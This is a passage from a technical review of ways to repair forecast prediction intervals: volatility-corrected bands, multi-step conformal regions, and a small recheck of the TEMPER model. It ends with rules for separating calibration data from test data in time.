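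Coverage was still too low on days when the outcome exceeded the 95th percentile of the local climate, and the correction hardly helped for extreme precipitation. Part of the shortfall comes from choosing days by their outcomes, but the method also widens or narrows the band equally on both sides, so it cannot remove a bias. Xie and colleagues mention a recent variant that estimates the bias from errors as they arrive and re-centres the band.

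### Errors that change size suddenly

An update that uses only hits and misses reacts in the same way to a miss by 0.1 units and a miss by 10. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, use the size of the error as well. They divide each error by the forecast's own measure of spread to get $e_t$, then predict the scale $s_t$ of the next one with a model from finance called GARCH:

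$$s_t^2 = \omega + a\,e_{t-1}^2 + b\,s_{t-1}^2$$

Suppose $\omega = 0.1$, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, and the current scale is 1. An error of 5 raises the next variance to 0.1 + 5 + 0.7 = 5.8, so the band immediately becomes 2.4 times as wide. An adaptive band with a step of 0.1 would grow by less than 0.1 units at each end. The quick reaction helps if the large error marks the start of a volatile period, but it widens the band unnecessarily if the error was isolated.

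They tested the method on three foundation models and four real series, using 80% bands. To see whether coverage was steady, they computed it over every run of 100 consecutive forecasts and took the root-mean-square distance from 80%. The table shows the results for the model TimesFM on New York electricity demand, one to four steps ahead.

| Band | Overall coverage | Typical distance of 100-forecast coverage from 80% | Median width, relative to the model's own band |
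|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM's own | 72.1% | 10.3 points | 1.00 |
| Adaptive conformal | 78.9% | 16.1 points | 1.50 |
| Quantile tracking, another adaptive method | 79.1% | 12.6 points | 1.46 |
| Volatility-corrected | 79.1% | 4.8 points | 1.19 |

The three repaired bands have nearly the same overall coverage, but only the volatility-corrected band has steady coverage. If the hits were independent and every band had exactly 80% coverage, chance alone would produce a typical distance of 4 points, so the volatility-corrected band has little room to improve. The other two methods corrected the average but made coverage less steady than before.

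The volatility-corrected band was the steadiest in nearly all the comparisons that used 80% bands. Its advantage shrinks at longer lead times because a GARCH forecast soon returns to the average variance. For bike rentals 9 to 16 steps ahead, its coverage was about 85%, and it was wider than the models' own bands.

### Overlapping error windows

Forecasts several steps ahead raise another problem, because the latest ones have no outcomes yet and the errors of earlier ones overlap. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) builds a region meant to contain the whole path of the next $H$ values. The method divides each squared error by the recent average at the same lead time, then averages the results over the $H$ lead times to get one score for each origin. It uses only origins whose $H$ outcomes have all arrived, and gives more weight to those with conditions like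 the present.

Neighbouring scores share observations, so they contain less information than their number suggests. If the model learns from the last $L$ observations and the averages use $M$ past errors, each score spans $D = M+L+2H-2$ steps. The horizon counts twice because the score looks ahead over $H$ steps and also uses past forecasts up to $H$ steps old. He and Yang prove that the coverage error is at most a constant times

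$$n^{-\zeta/(2\zeta+m)} + \sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of usable scores, $m$ is the number of variables that describe the conditions, and $\zeta$, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the errors vary with them. The second term is the price of overlap. Doubling the span raises it by 41%, and halving it takes four times as many scores.

Weighting by conditions made coverage more even. For hourly bike rentals one step ahead, ordinary split conformal bands covered 90.3% of outcomes overall, against a target of 90%, but coverage ranged from 80.7% to 100% across four groups of similar cases. A one-step version of He and Yang's method covered between 88.4% and 91.0% in the same groups, with bands 12% narrower. For whole ten-hour paths of wind generation, their regions covered 90.4% overall but only 84.3% in one group. The theory assumes that the series doesn't drift, and He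 and Yang leave drifting series to future work.

### A recheck with 24 forecasts

Success on a small test set is weak evidence that a repair works. *TEMPER* (Vercellino, 2026) presents a neural forecasting model and tests it on three artificial daily series, with forecasts 1, 5, 20 and 60 days ahead from eight origins. The model's 90% bands contained only 68.8% of the 96 outcomes. Vercellino then used the first six origins for calibration and compared several repairs on the last two, which left 24 test cases (3 series × 2 origins × 4 horizons). The Wilson intervals in the table are calculated as if these cases were independent.

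| Band | Hits out of 24 | Coverage | Wilson interval for true coverage | Average width, % of series level | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | 54.2% | 35% to 72% | 6.2 | 29.5 |
| 1.5 times as wide | 19 | 79.2% | 60% to 91% | 9.4 | 19.5 |
| Twice as wide | 22 | 91.7% | 74% to 98% | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| Split conformal, past errors | 20 | 83.3% | 64% to 93% | 21.9 | 22.2 |
| Split conformal, errors relative to width | 23 | 95.8% | 80% to 99% | 17.7 | 18.4 |

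The original bands clearly fail, but all four repairs are compatible with 90% coverage. The band 1.5 times as wide and the band twice as wide differ by only three hits. A band with 80% true coverage would get at least 22 hits out of 24 about 11% of the time.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the cases are not independent. The same shocks in the first days affect all four forecasts from an origin, and the two test origins are only 35 days apart, so their 60-day forecasts overlap by 25 days.

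Doubling had the best interval score, but it was selected as the best repair and evaluated on the same 24 cases. The earlier data suggest a smaller factor. The original bands contained 53 of the 72 outcomes from the first six origins, or 74%. If errors were normally distributed, this would require a factor of about 1.5, which gave 79.2% coverage on the later cases. Vercellino does not claim that doubling is the best choice in general and recommends larger calibration sets.

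### The rule for rechecking

In a sound recheck, the forecaster fits the correction on earlier data, leaves a gap at least as long as the lead time, tests the corrected band on later data, and reports the band's width along with its coverage. The forecaster has to make every choice, including which correction to use, before looking at the test data.

The gap between the fitting and test sets keeps the same shocks from affecting both. Suppose an operator issues hourly forecasts 24 hours ahead and fits a repair on those issued up to the end of June. The last one verifies late on 1 July, so the operator skips the forecasts issued that day and starts the test with those issued on 2 July. For a band built from a lagged ensemble, the gap has to match the longest lead time. It should be longer if stormy periods make errors large for weeks.

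The TEMPER test left too short a gap between its calibration and test origins for its longest forecasts. The last calibration origin was 8 February 2022, and its 60-day outcome arrived on 9 April, after the first test origin on 15 March. A forecaster working in real time could not have used that error to set the March band. This problem affects the two conformal repairs but not the fixed factors.

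A record may be too short to split by time. With about 32 target years of German data, Krüger and Plett left out one year at a time and fitted the bands on all the others, including later ones. This uses the data efficiently, but for forecasts more than a year ahead, the errors for neighbouring years share some of the same shocks, so the test is not fully independent.

Their results for American inflation show why coverage and width should be judged together. Professional forecasters' own 80% bands contained 85.9% of outcomes, and bands from a normal model of past errors contained 78.4%. But the forecasters' bands were wider, averaging 2.25 percentage points compared with 1.30, and their interval score was worse, at 3.35 compared with 2.65.
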